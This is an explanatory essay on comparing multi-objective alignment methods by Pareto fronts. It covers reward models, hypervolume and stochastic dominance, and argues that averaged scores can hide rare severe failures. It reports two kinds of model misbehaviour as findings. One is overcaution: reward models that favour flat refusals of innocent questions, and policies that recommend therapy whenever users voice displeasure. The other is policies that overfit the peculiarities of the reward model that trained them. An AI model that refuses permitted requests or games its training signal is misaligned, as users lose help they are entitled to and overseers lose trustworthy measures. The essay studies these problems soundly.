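# Can Pareto front comparisons hide unacceptable behavior in aligned models?

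## How alignment methods are compared on several goals at once

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model toward several goals at once, most often helpfulness and harmlessness. Improving a model on one goal can make it worse on another, so researchers seldom rank methods by a single number. They score each trained model on every goal, average the scores over many prompts, and plot the results with one axis per goal. The models on the outer edge of the plot form the Pareto front, which means that no other model in the comparison does better than them on every goal. A model on the front can still give some answers that no developer would want to release, because the front only shows how its average scores compare with those of the other models.

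### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Many of the methods in these comparisons build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-stage version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model to score responses numerically. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty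 for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The language model in this last stage is called the policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF after instruction tuning and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some newer methods train directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Reward scores can still be used to evaluate the trained models, as in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025).

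A reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that raters choose A about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts about 88 percent. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change these predictions, so the training data cannot determine which score should count as zero. Ouyang and colleagues chose the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0, but another team could choose a different reference point or none.

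The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted a separate baseline from the scores on each prompt, which left every ranking within a prompt intact, and then kept the top-scoring 30 percent of responses from the whole pool. Subtracting the baselines lowered human raters' average helpfulness rating for the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, across six open reward models. On a Pareto plot, such offsets don't change the difference between two policies' average scores if both policies answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores them. The offsets do change the averages themselves, so an average harmlessness of 1.2 could describe a very safe policy or a poor one, depending on where the scale starts.

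The unit of a reward model's score is also hard to interpret. A one-point gap between two responses reflects how reliably raters pick one over the other, and raters can agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference. There is also no natural rate for trading a point of helpfulness against a point of harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe the scores from their reward models, which they call preference models, as "not directly meaningful" and compare differences between scores instead.

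### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Suppose a user asks how to open a pin-tumbler lock without the key. One response explains the tools and movements step by step. Another is only "I can't help with that." A helpfulness reward model might give the explanation 2.0 and the refusal −1.0, while a harmlessness reward model gives them −0.5 and 1.5. With equal weights, the explanation wins by 0.75 to 0.25. With three quarters of the weight on harmlessness, the refusal wins by 0.875 to 0.125, and the scores alone can't determine which weighting is right.

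The two goals do conflict, but not completely. A third response might ask whether the user is locked out of their own home and explain how to find a locksmith. If it scores 0.5 on helpfulness and 1.5 on harmlessness, it beats the refusal on one axis and ties it on the other, so no sensible weighting would favor the refusal.

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in human preference data. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behavior. A reward model trained mainly on one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. This was partly due to how the team collected the data. Workers in the adversarial conversations always picked the worse answer, so the dataset had few examples of thoughtful replies to dangerous requests, and a flat "I can't answer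 that" was probably enough for a very good score. Larger reward models also performed better on both datasets at once, so the size of the conflict depends on the models and the data as well as on the two goals.

*EvoPref* (2026) reports the same pattern among trained policies. It uses an evolutionary search to collect policies with different trade-offs, and reports a correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness. However, selecting policies because they trade one goal against another tends to produce a negative correlation, so the figure describes the collected policies better than it describes the goals.

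A developer who trains a model on a single score has to decide at some point which goals take priority when they conflict. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training, then told the labelers who judged the final models to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that is what the team "really care about".

### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

The usual formal treatment begins with averages. Write rᵢ(x, y) for the score that reward model i gives to response y on prompt x. The expected reward of a policy π on that objective is

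Jᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ(x, y)], with x drawn from a set of prompts and y drawn from π's responses to x.

With two objectives, J(π) = (J₁(π), J₂(π)) is the policy's point on the plot. Researchers estimate it by sampling responses to test prompts and averaging their scores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) warns that estimates from training may be noisy or biased, and recommends a separate, thorough evaluation before anyone selects a policy.

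A weighted sum reduces the point to one number, w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π). The weights are positive, sum to one, and form the preference vector. Pareto dominance uses no weights. Policy π dominates policy π′ if Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(π′) on every objective and Jᵢ(π) > Jᵢ(π′) on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy under comparison dominates.

Suppose policy A averages 0.80 on helpfulness and 0.60 on harmlessness, B averages 0.60 and 0.90, and C averages 0.55 and 0.70, where higher is better. B dominates C, which scores lower on both goals. A does not dominate C, because C is more harmless, and neither A nor B dominates the other. The front therefore consists of A and B. A weighted sum is highest for A when helpfulness has more than 0.6 of the weight and for B when it has less, and it is never highest for C.

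Weighted sums can also miss policies that belong on the front, such as an added policy D that averages 0.70 on both axes. Nothing dominates D, but either A or B has a higher sum for every weighting because D lies below the straight line between them. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, give this as a reason to search for fronts by other means. Hayes and colleagues describe an easier remedy, mixing policies at random. A system that used A for half of its answers and B for the other half would average 0.70 and 0.75, and would dominate D. They add that random choice is not always welcome, and that a patient would probably object to having medicines chosen that way.

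Researchers often compare whole fronts by their hypervolume, which is the area between the front and a chosen reference point, or the volume when there are more than two objectives. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the measure to Zitzler and Thiele (1998). With (0, 0) as the reference point, A covers a rectangle of area 0.48 and B covers one of area 0.54. The rectangles overlap by 0.36, so the front has a hypervolume of 0.66. Adding C doesn't change the hypervolume, because B's rectangle already contains C.

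The hypervolume depends on the reference point, which researchers may choose arbitrarily, as Hayes and colleagues note. They also find hypervolume hard to interpret, because it corresponds to no real-world notion of value and because one extreme policy can raise it more than a useful policy in the middle. In the example, adding D to A and B raises the hypervolume by 0.01, while adding a reckless policy with a helpfulness of 1.00 and a harmlessness of 0.30 raises it by 0.06. If the reference point moves up to a harmlessness of 0.65, neither the reckless policy nor A adds anything. Kong and colleagues place their reference point at −0.1 on each axis, below every candidate, so every policy on the front counts toward the total, however low one of its scores is.

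### How researchers produce a front

A single trained policy gives only one point, and there are three common ways to get more. The simplest is to repeat the whole training run for each preference vector, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Another is to train one model per objective and then average the models' parameters in varying proportions, as Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) do in *Rewarded soups*. A third is to train one model on prompts that state the weighting or the target scores, so that a user can change the trade-off by changing the prompt. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) surveys all three.

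Moving along a Pareto front visibly changes the answers. In a case study in *Beyond Compromise* (2026), responses become steadily more detailed and informative as the weight on helpfulness increases.

### What the comparison is for

One reason to compare Pareto fronts is that it is hard to choose how much weight to give each goal. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* says that helpfulness and harmlessness have "no natural scalarization", meaning that no obvious formula combines them into one number. According to Hayes and colleagues, engineers who pick a formula anyway tend to guess at some weights, train, look at the behavior, and adjust the weights until the behavior seems tolerable. This partly blind search can stop far short of the best available policy. It also leaves engineers to make a decision that belongs to somebody else, such as the government that is responsible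 for a reservoir and must weigh irrigation against the risk of floods. With a front, the people responsible can see the trade-offs of each choice before they make it, and can choose again when their priorities change.

Separate scores also make failures easier to explain. In an example from the same guide, a robot destroys a vase. From a single combined score, the owner would learn only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. From separate objectives, the owner would learn that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 percent. The owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority.

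Something similar happened early in a language model training project, when Bai and colleagues found that many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When the team tracked scores on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately, the harmlessness score was already at the upper end of the range in the human data, while the helpfulness score could still improve. An average of the two scores could have risen throughout. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

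These are good reasons to keep the axes separate, but the front alone doesn't settle which policy to choose. Hayes and colleagues themselves advise starting from whatever is known about what users value, since a front can include policies of very little use to the people they affect.

### Three senses of "unacceptable"

A policy can be unacceptable because its average on some objective is below a safety floor, the minimum level of safety it must meet regardless of its other scores. If a developer requires an average harmlessness of 0.65, policy A fails but is still on the front. Models that Bai and colleagues trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both goals, yet such a model can still be at the helpful end of a front. This is the easiest of the three failures to see on a plot, if the floor is drawn and the scale is anchored. Some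 methods build the floor into training. Safe RLHF, for example, limits the average score from a cost model (a reward model for harm, where higher means worse).

Averaging makes rare severe responses harder to see. If every response from one policy scores 0.90 on harmlessness, and another policy scores about 0.91 on 99 responses out of 100 and 0 on the other, both average 0.90 and occupy the same point on the axis. Hayes and colleagues distinguish situations where people care about the average over many runs from those where they care about a single outcome. They put medical treatment in the second group because a patient lives with one result. A user who receives dangerous advice is in much the same position. Bai and colleagues used the raw reward score as their training signal but conceded that they had no good reason to, and noted in a footnote that a stronger penalty for bad behavior might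 improve the worst outputs.

A Pareto front can also hide harmful behavior that no axis measures. Bai and colleagues did not give honesty its own axis. They told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. In one test, the reward models scored two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other answer was fluent but wrong, giving the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. The reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. Such an error can therefore raise a policy's helpfulness score and move its point outward on the plot.

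## Theory: what dominance on average scores does and does not guarantee

If model A Pareto-dominates model B, A scores higher under any formula that uses only the average scores and rises when one of them rises, including every weighted sum with positive weights. People who disagree about how much a point of helpfulness is worth can therefore still agree that A is better, if they judge the models only by their averages. However, dominance does not limit how often A fails, and it only loosely limits how badly A fails.

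### A dominant model with severe failures

Suppose a reward model scores the harmlessness of two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts. Model B scores 7 every time. Model A scores 8 on 980 prompts and −10 on the other 20, where −10 means a severe failure, such as usable instructions for poisoning someone. A's average is

(980 × 8 + 20 × (−10)) / 1,000 = (7,840 − 200) / 1,000 = 7.64

A also averages 7.0 for helpfulness, against 6.5 for B. A scores higher on both axes, so it dominates B and removes it from the Pareto front. Yet 2 percent of A's responses are severe failures, while B has none.

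A would keep its lead at a much higher failure rate. If a share p of its responses fail, its average harmlessness is 8(1 − p) − 10p, or 8 − 18p. This is above 7 when p is below 1/18, or about 5.6 percent.

| A's severe failures per 1,000 responses | A's average harmlessness | B's average harmlessness | Does A dominate B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 20 | 7.64 | 7.00 | Yes |
| 55 | 7.01 | 7.00 | Yes |
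| 56 | 6.99 | 7.00 | No |
| 100 | 6.20 | 7.00 | No |

The threshold is 1/18 because each of A's ordinary responses scores one point higher than B's and each failure scores 17 points lower, so 17 slightly more harmless answers offset one severe failure. Nobody chose that ratio, which comes from the reward model's scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer a response that scores 7 to one that scores −10 more than 99.99 percent of the time, and the same is true if the bad response scores −50. Comparing the two responses directly therefore gives almost no information about whether −10 or −50 is right, although comparing them with responses of intermediate quality gives some. The score still affects the ranking, because at a failure rate of 2 percent, A loses its dominance if each failure scores below −42.

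B does better on other summaries of the same scores. The lowest score is −10 for A and 7 for B. The average score of the worst 5 percent of responses, called conditional value at risk, is 0.8 for A and 7 for B.

### The utility of the average and the average utility

Researchers who study decisions with several objectives often describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which turns all the scores of one outcome into a single number for how good that outcome is. There are then two ways to value a policy. One is to average the scores and apply the utility function to the averages. The other is to apply the function to every outcome and average the results:

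Utility of the average: u(E[r₁], E[r₂])

Average utility: E[u(r₁, r₂)]

The utility of the average is called "scalarised expected returns", and the average utility is called "expected scalarised returns". A Pareto front contains only the averages, so it suits people who judge by the utility of the average.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable. A risky plan has an even chance of full efficacy with no comfort, (1, 0), and full comfort with no efficacy, (0, 1), so its expected values are (0.5, 0.5). A steady plan gives (0.45, 0.45) for certain. The risky plan dominates the steady one on expected values, even though it never provides both efficacy and comfort.

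The patient wants to balance the two goals, so the example uses the product of efficacy and comfort as the utility function. Both outcomes of the risky plan have a product of 0, so its average utility is 0. The steady plan has an average utility of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Applying the function to the averages instead would reverse the order, giving 0.25 for the risky plan and 0.2025 for the steady one. The patient will probably go through treatment only once, so Röpke and colleagues conclude that the steady plan is better.

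Average utility depends on which scores occur together, as well as on the spread of each score. Suppose a third plan has an even chance of (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its expected values are again (0.5, 0.5), and each objective is again 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, but its average utility is 0.5 because the good scores occur together. Separate histograms for each objective could not distinguish this plan from the risky one. A language model that behaved like the risky plan would answer half of its prompts fully and dangerously, and refuse the other half. Its average scores could be better than those of a model that gives moderately useful, safe answers throughout.

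Average utility doesn't always favor the more cautious option. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, compare two lotteries with two objectives each. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, so its average is (3, 3). The second gives (1, 3) nine times out of ten and (10, 2) otherwise, so its average is (1.9, 2.9), which is worse on both objectives. For a person whose utility is the sum of the squared scores, the utility of the average is 18 for the first lottery and 12.02 for the second, but the average utility is 19 for the first and 19.4 for the second. This person would choose the dominated lottery because squaring gives the rare 10 so much weight.

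A simple utility function reverses the ranking of models A and B. Suppose a user counts any response with a harmlessness of at least 0 as worth 1 and any other response as worth 0. The average scores of 7.64 and 7 are both above 0, so the utility of the average is 1 for both models. But the average utility is 0.98 for A and 1 for B.

### Dominance over whole distributions

A stricter comparison uses all of the scores. For a single objective, one policy has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it is at least as likely to score above z, whatever threshold z anyone picks:

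P(X > z) ≥ P(Y > z) for every z

Neither model passes this test against the other. A scores above 98 percent of the time when the threshold is 7.5, and B never does. When the threshold is 0, B always scores above it, but A does so only 98 percent of the time.

If one score distribution first-order stochastically dominates another, its average is at least as high. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, following the economist Elmar Wolfstetter, prove this from the fact that the average of a non-negative score equals the area under the curve of P(X > z) from z = 0 upward. The dominant distribution's curve is never below the other's, so the area under it cannot be smaller.

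The same areas show why a higher average does not imply stochastic dominance. Adding 10 points to every score in the example makes all the scores nonnegative. B's curve is then at 1 from 0 to 17, an area of 17, and A's is at 0.98 from 0 to 18, an area of 17.64. A's curve is lower than B's up to 17, which loses it an area of 0.02 × 17 = 0.34, and higher between 17 and 18, which gains it 0.98. The difference, 0.64, is A's lead in average harmlessness. A higher average only requires the gains to be larger than the losses, while stochastic dominance allows no losses at any threshold.

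Röpke and colleagues extend the idea to several objectives with a criterion they call distributional dominance. One policy dominates another if it meets two conditions. First, for every set of thresholds, one per objective, it is no more likely than the other policy to score at or below all of them at once. Second, on at least one objective taken alone, its score distribution has strict first-order stochastic dominance over the other's.

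Distributional dominance implies Pareto dominance. If the thresholds for all objectives but one are so high that no score could exceed them, the joint condition reduces to first-order stochastic dominance on the remaining objective. The dominant policy's average on that objective is therefore at least as high as the other policy's, and the same argument applies to every objective. The strict improvement condition makes at least one average higher, so the policy is also Pareto dominant.

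The medical example shows that Pareto dominance does not imply distributional dominance. The risky plan has better averages, but it has zero efficacy half of the time, which never happens under the steady plan. The risky plan therefore fails the test when the efficacy threshold is 0 and the comfort threshold is very high.

Even a distributionally dominant option can be worse for some people. Röpke and colleagues prove, for two objectives, that distributional dominance gives a higher average utility to people for whom an extra point on one objective is worth no more when the other is already high. Such people would prefer an even chance of (1, 0) and (0, 1) to an even chance of (1, 1) and (0, 0), because they want to avoid the outcome that is bad on both objectives. The patient with the product utility has the opposite preference, since efficacy is worth more to this patient when comfort is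 high. The theorem does not cover this patient, and its conclusion can fail for them. An even chance of (1.1, 0) and (0, 1) distributionally dominates an even chance of (1, 1) and (0, 0), yet its average product utility is 0, compared with 0.5 for the dominated option.

A simpler and stricter condition removes this exception. If A's response to every prompt scores at least as high as B's on every objective, then A's average utility is at least as high for anyone who never prefers a lower score. Real models rarely meet this condition over 1,000 prompts, but a comparison can still report how many responses got worse and by how much. In the example, 20 responses got worse by 17 points each.

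Stricter criteria leave more pairs of policies unranked. Röpke and colleagues generated random decision problems in three sizes, five of each, and counted the policies that no other policy distributionally dominated. The largest problems, with 15 states and four actions, had 639 such policies on average, of which only 3.4 percent were on the Pareto front. The smallest problems had 13 on average, of which about 40 percent were on the front. A Pareto front can therefore exclude many policies that somebody might reasonably want, although random problems have less structure than real ones. But nobody could sensibly choose among 639 policies without help. The paper also describes a way to reduce the set by removing any policy that a mixture of others distributionally dominates, which left about half of the policies in the largest problems.

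Stochastic dominance can be too strict for comparing language models. A model that fails severely once in a million responses cannot dominate a model that never does, however much better its other answers are. Many developers would accept that risk for a large enough improvement. The test would correctly identify a tradeoff, but it could not determine whether the improvement justifies the risk.

### Every model on a front can be unacceptable

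Pareto dominance only compares models with each other, so it sets no absolute standard for a model to meet. If every harmlessness score in the example were 20 points lower, A would still dominate B, even though both averages would be far below zero. Whether a model is on the front also depends on which other models are compared, so a researcher can put a poor model on the front by leaving out the better ones.

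If one model has the highest average on any axis, with no ties, it is always on the front because no other model matches it on that axis. With 56 severe failures per 1,000 responses, A no longer dominates B, but it stays on the front. Even if all 1,000 responses were severe failures and A's average harmlessness fell to −10, its helpfulness of 7.0 would keep it there.

Economists have known about this problem for decades. In economics, each axis usually measures how well off one person is. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and a society is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible. When two people split a pie and a third gets nothing, the division is Pareto optimal, because any slice for the third person would have to come from one of the others.

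In *Pareto's Revenge*, Kanbur (2005) recalls a seminar at which the economist Amartya Sen remarked, "A society can be Pareto Optimal and still be perfectly disgusting." In a footnote, Kanbur traces the remark to Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.

In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his 1998 Nobel lecture, Sen explains how economists came to rely on the Pareto criterion despite its limits. Utilitarians had added up everyone's utility and ignored how the total was distributed. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparing utility between people had no scientific basis. Welfare economists then fell back on the Pareto criterion, which doesn't require such comparisons but cannot address distribution either. Sen concludes that broader social judgments require a further criterion.

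The usual plot for language models combines the two approaches. Each average adds up gains and losses over all prompts, as the utilitarians did over people, and researchers then compare the averages axis by axis, without weights. This comparison guarantees less than a Pareto improvement in an economy, which leaves no person worse off, because both average scores can improve while many users end up worse off. If each prompt had its own harmlessness axis, A would not dominate B, because it does worse on 20 of them.

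This is close to the reason Kanbur gives for returning to the Pareto criterion after rejecting it as a young man. He had objected that taking a dollar from a billionaire to give to a pauper did not count as an improvement under the criterion. Later he became uneasy about the alternative of adding up gains and losses in an index. In his example, two people are equally poor. One reform makes one of them better off by 100 and the other worse off by 30, so their total shortfall from the poverty line shrinks by 70. Another reform makes each of them better off by 30, so the shortfall shrinks by only 60. The first reform therefore scores better on the index, even though it harms someone. Different weights could change this result, but Kanbur argues that similar cases would arise with any weights, because the problem is aggregation itself.

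### A front contains many models, and a developer usually deploys one

A Pareto front also does not identify a single best point, which the word "optimal" makes easy to overlook. Crooked Timber's *The most misleading definition in economics* (2015) points out that the word ordinarily implies a unique best outcome, but a Pareto-optimal situation need not be one. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020) calls choosing a Pareto optimum an "incomplete solution" for the same reason. In an economy, choosing among points on the frontier is a question of fairness, which is often the question people wanted to answer.

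Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the learning phase, an algorithm produces a set of policies. In the selection phase, the user's preferences become known and the user picks one. In the execution phase, the system runs it. A comparison of fronts evaluates the learning phase, but a user of the finished system encounters only the selected policy.

A method can therefore have the better front without producing an acceptable model. Suppose method A trains three models with average helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (9, 2), (8, 4) and (6, 6.5), and method B trains three with (7, 3), (6, 5) and (5, 7.5). Measured from (0, 0), A's front has a hypervolume of 49 and B's has 45.5. A's models also dominate two of B's. But if the developer requires an average harmlessness of at least 7, only B's model at (5, 7.5) is acceptable. Measuring hypervolume from the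 required minimum would avoid this particular mistake.

Some methods let users set the weighting of objectives through the prompt, so a developer can deploy the whole front at once. Users can then reach every point on it, including the one with the lowest harmlessness. A safety floor would have to hold at every point, and neither the hypervolume nor the quality of the best compromise shows whether it does.

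### Qualities without an axis

Dominance on two axes implies nothing about a third. Suppose that A averages 4 for honesty and B averages 6. A would dominate B in a plot of helpfulness and harmlessness, but neither would dominate if the plot also included honesty. Adding an axis can remove dominance in this way, but it can create dominance only between models that tie on every existing axis. Any claim of dominance is therefore provisional, because the dominant model might be worse on a quality that the plot omits.

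Measuring more qualities is the obvious remedy, but it makes it less likely that one model dominates another. If two models' scores were unrelated and each model were equally likely to be ahead on any axis, one would dominate the other half of the time with two axes, about 6 percent of the time with five, and about once in 500 comparisons with ten. Real scores are often correlated, and the decline would usually be slower when good models tend to be good at everything. Still, with enough axes, almost every model is on the front, and somebody then has to decide which qualities matter most.

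### When dominance is enough

These limitations do not make dominance useless for safety. Suppose a baseline model meets a safety floor f on some measure, and a new model dominates it in a comparison that includes that measure. Then

J(new) ≥ J(baseline) ≥ f

so the new model meets the floor too. The argument can be repeated for each later version, which makes dominance a reasonable test for updates to a model that people already have good reason to accept. It also answers part of the objection that dominance is only relative, because a comparison with an acceptable baseline has an absolute standard built into it.

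A model that dominates a baseline is guaranteed to meet only the minimum that the baseline meets on the plotted measure. Model B has an average harmlessness of at least 7, and none of its responses score below 0. Model A dominates B, so its average is also at least 7, but 20 of its responses score below 0. The guarantee also applies to true averages, while researchers have only estimates. With 1,000 independent prompts, A's average harmlessness has a standard error of about 0.08, so a measured lead of 0.05 over a baseline that barely met the minimum would not be convincing evidence that A meets it.

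A developer who worries about severe failures can make their frequency an axis. If each response scores 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise, the average score is the model's failure rate on that set of prompts. Model A fails on 2 percent of the prompts and model B on none, so A no longer dominates B. If a baseline fails on 0.1 percent of the prompts and a new model dominates it with this axis included, the new model fails on at most 0.1 percent of them.

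A failure rate does not measure severity. Two models can both fail 2 percent of the time when one produces insults and the other produces instructions for making a poison. A developer could give worse failures higher scores and average those, but the average would again depend on an exchange rate, such as how many insults are as bad as one set of instructions. Using a separate failure rate for each level of severity avoids choosing an exchange rate but adds more axes to the comparison.

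Averages are also sufficient when a person's utility is a weighted sum of the scores, because the utility of the average and the average utility are then the same:

w₁E[r₁] + w₂E[r₂] = E[w₁r₁ + w₂r₂]

Someone with this kind of utility trades one objective for another at the same rate everywhere on the scale, and so would accept one severe failure in return for 17 slightly better answers. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues note that a requirement to reach a minimum on each objective does not fit this form. In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any shortfall in harmlessness.

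The remaining case is repeated use where only the total matters, not its timing. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues illustrate it with a power plant. If regulations cap the plant's emissions over a year, daily emissions can vary, and the average is the right thing to compare. If the plant pays a fine for each day above a limit, the whole distribution matters. With a daily limit of 100 tons, a plant that emits 99 tons every day never pays a fine. A plant that emits 90 tons on nine days out of ten and 150 tons on the tenth has a lower average, 96 tons, but pays a fine every tenth day.

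The cost of computing a language model's answers resembles the yearly cap, and so does the time a regular user loses to unnecessarily long replies. Harmlessness is different, even for a model that answers millions of prompts a day. That volume makes the average predictable, but the harm from a dangerous answer still falls on the person who follows it, and slightly better answers to other people do not compensate that person.

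## How published papers have reported their results

Averages would be easier to rely on if researchers also reported how often their models fail and how badly. Five papers from 2022 to 2026 show how much of this researchers have reported. The earliest is by Bai and colleagues, who produced HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preference comparisons that the other four papers use.

The other four each propose a training method and compare it with older ones. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets users steer a model by writing target scores into the prompt. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), or GAPO, uses training updates meant to improve the model on every goal at once. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a separate model for each weighting of the goals, using a small set of high-scoring examples. *Which Preferences to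 Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes MAESTRO, which trains one model for all weightings and concentrates on those on which the model performs worst.

These papers share data and baselines, and some share reward models, so readers can follow a scorer or a method from one paper to the next. But five related papers are not a random sample, and they cannot show how common any practice is across the field.

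| Paper | Axes | Scorer | Same scorer in training? | Hypervolume reference point | Test prompts | Human ratings | Failure rate | Tail measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Crowdworkers | Same pool of workers supplied the training data | No hypervolume | Live conversations | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humor; summary quality, faithfulness | Open reward models | Yes | No hypervolume | 2,000 | No | No | No |
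| Li and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Reward and cost models; GPT-4o | Yes, except GPT-4o | No hypervolume | 8,210 and 8,552; 212 for GPT-4o | No | Share of harmful responses | No |
| Gu and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humor; summary quality, faithfulness | Open reward models | Yes | Not in main text | Not in main text | No | Share of broken responses | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness, humor; summary quality, faithfulness | Open reward models | Yes, with one separate check | Just below the worst result | About 3,000, 8,500 and 2,000 | No | No | No |

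The entries for Bai and colleagues describe their headline comparison, and those for Li and Gu describe the main text of each paper.

### Human ratings

Bai and colleagues evaluated their finished models mainly by having crowdworkers choose between pairs of responses. They used the Elo rating system from chess to convert these choices into one score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

This is a demanding test of harmlessness because the people who judge the model are also attacking it. However, Elo scores are relative. A worker who picks the more harmful of two responses may have seen two dangerous ones or two safe ones, and the choice counts the same either way. The scores can therefore show that one model is less harmful than another, but not how often either is harmful.

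The team also tested whether a reward model reliably scores a policy that was trained on its scores. They split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies with the first reward model and scored them with both. The average scores were similar for about the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the first model's were higher because the policies had begun to fit its peculiarities. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem.

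Human judgments also differed from the reward models' scores. During training, the crowdworkers' Elo scores did not match the reward models' predictions. Separately, the team hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations and compared their answers with the model's. Crowdworkers preferred the model's answers only 56 percent of the time, but the reward models typically scored the model's answers higher than the writers'. Bai and colleagues suspected overfitting and also thought that many of the writers' questions were too easy.

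The paper by Bai and colleagues contains many sample responses, so readers can judge them without relying on a score. To avoid choosing flattering examples, the team generated 17 responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and printed the median one. The median response fairly represents typical behavior, but readers don't see the eight that ranked below it. The team acknowledged that they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior of our models" and called eliminating bad behavior in the worst case a clear next step.

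### The reward models in Rewards-in-Context

Yang and colleagues used reward models instead of human raters. Their method scores the responses in HH-RLHF, writes the scores into the prompts, and fine-tunes Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model, to produce the matching responses. A user can then request high scores. When the two goals are helpfulness and harmlessness, and harmlessness gets 80 percent of the weight, the standard formula requests the highest available harmlessness score and a helpfulness score 40 percent of the way up its range.

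To evaluate the method, the team generated responses to 2,000 test prompts at each weighting, with a limit of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. They scored the responses with the same reward models that had labeled the training data, then judged each method by how far out its curve of average scores lay.

The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models are fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 large, which has about 774 million parameters, roughly a ninth as many as the model they scored. Yang and colleagues do not report how often these reward models agree with people. For comparison, the final reward model in the paper by Bai and colleagues identified the response people preferred in 74 percent of comparisons from the paper's early data, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67 percent on data from later, better models, whose responses were harder to tell apart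 in quality.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues used the same two reward models, base model and 128-token limit, and many of the same training settings. Gu and colleagues also used Llama 2 7B, with open reward models for the same three qualities: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. Li and colleagues instead used a reward model and a cost model with about 7 billion parameters each.

Faults in a shared reward model can therefore affect several papers. The GPT-2 harmlessness model was trained on the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues had warned that a flat refusal was probably enough for a very good score on this data, and Lee and colleagues later found that the model did reward refusals of innocent questions.

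They also measured how often the two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order, using responses from a model they had not yet trained toward either goal. The rankings matched only 26 percent of the time, while those of two unrelated scorers would match about half the time. The response scored as more helpful was therefore usually also scored as more harmful.

The width of a Pareto front depends partly on how much the reward models disagree. On a summarization task, Lee and colleagues used two reward models that agreed 44 percent of the time. MAESTRO produced nearly identical responses at every weighting, so its front shrank to a single point, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly. Yang and colleagues also found no clear front when they used two reward models with similar training data. A wide front can therefore result from how the reward models learned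 to score two goals, as well as from a real conflict between those goals.

### The same method in different papers

Even papers that share a base model and reward models have ranked the same methods differently. Yang and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context had a better Pareto front than Rewarded Soups, an older method that averages the parameters of separately trained models. Gu and colleagues also ranked Rewards-in-Context higher, with a hypervolume of 0.63 against 0.36. Lee and colleagues found the opposite, with 6.60 for Rewards-in-Context and 8.79 for Rewarded Soups.

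Different datasets may explain part of the reversal. Gu and colleagues used HH-RLHF, while the figures from Lee and colleagues come from BeaverTails, which has longer prompts and more harmful requests. The teams also trained the older methods themselves, and small training choices can affect the results. Lee and colleagues tested Bone Soups, a variant of Rewarded Soups that first trains its models on skewed mixtures of the goals. The Bone Soups front collapsed at some settings, including the one the method's creators had recommended.

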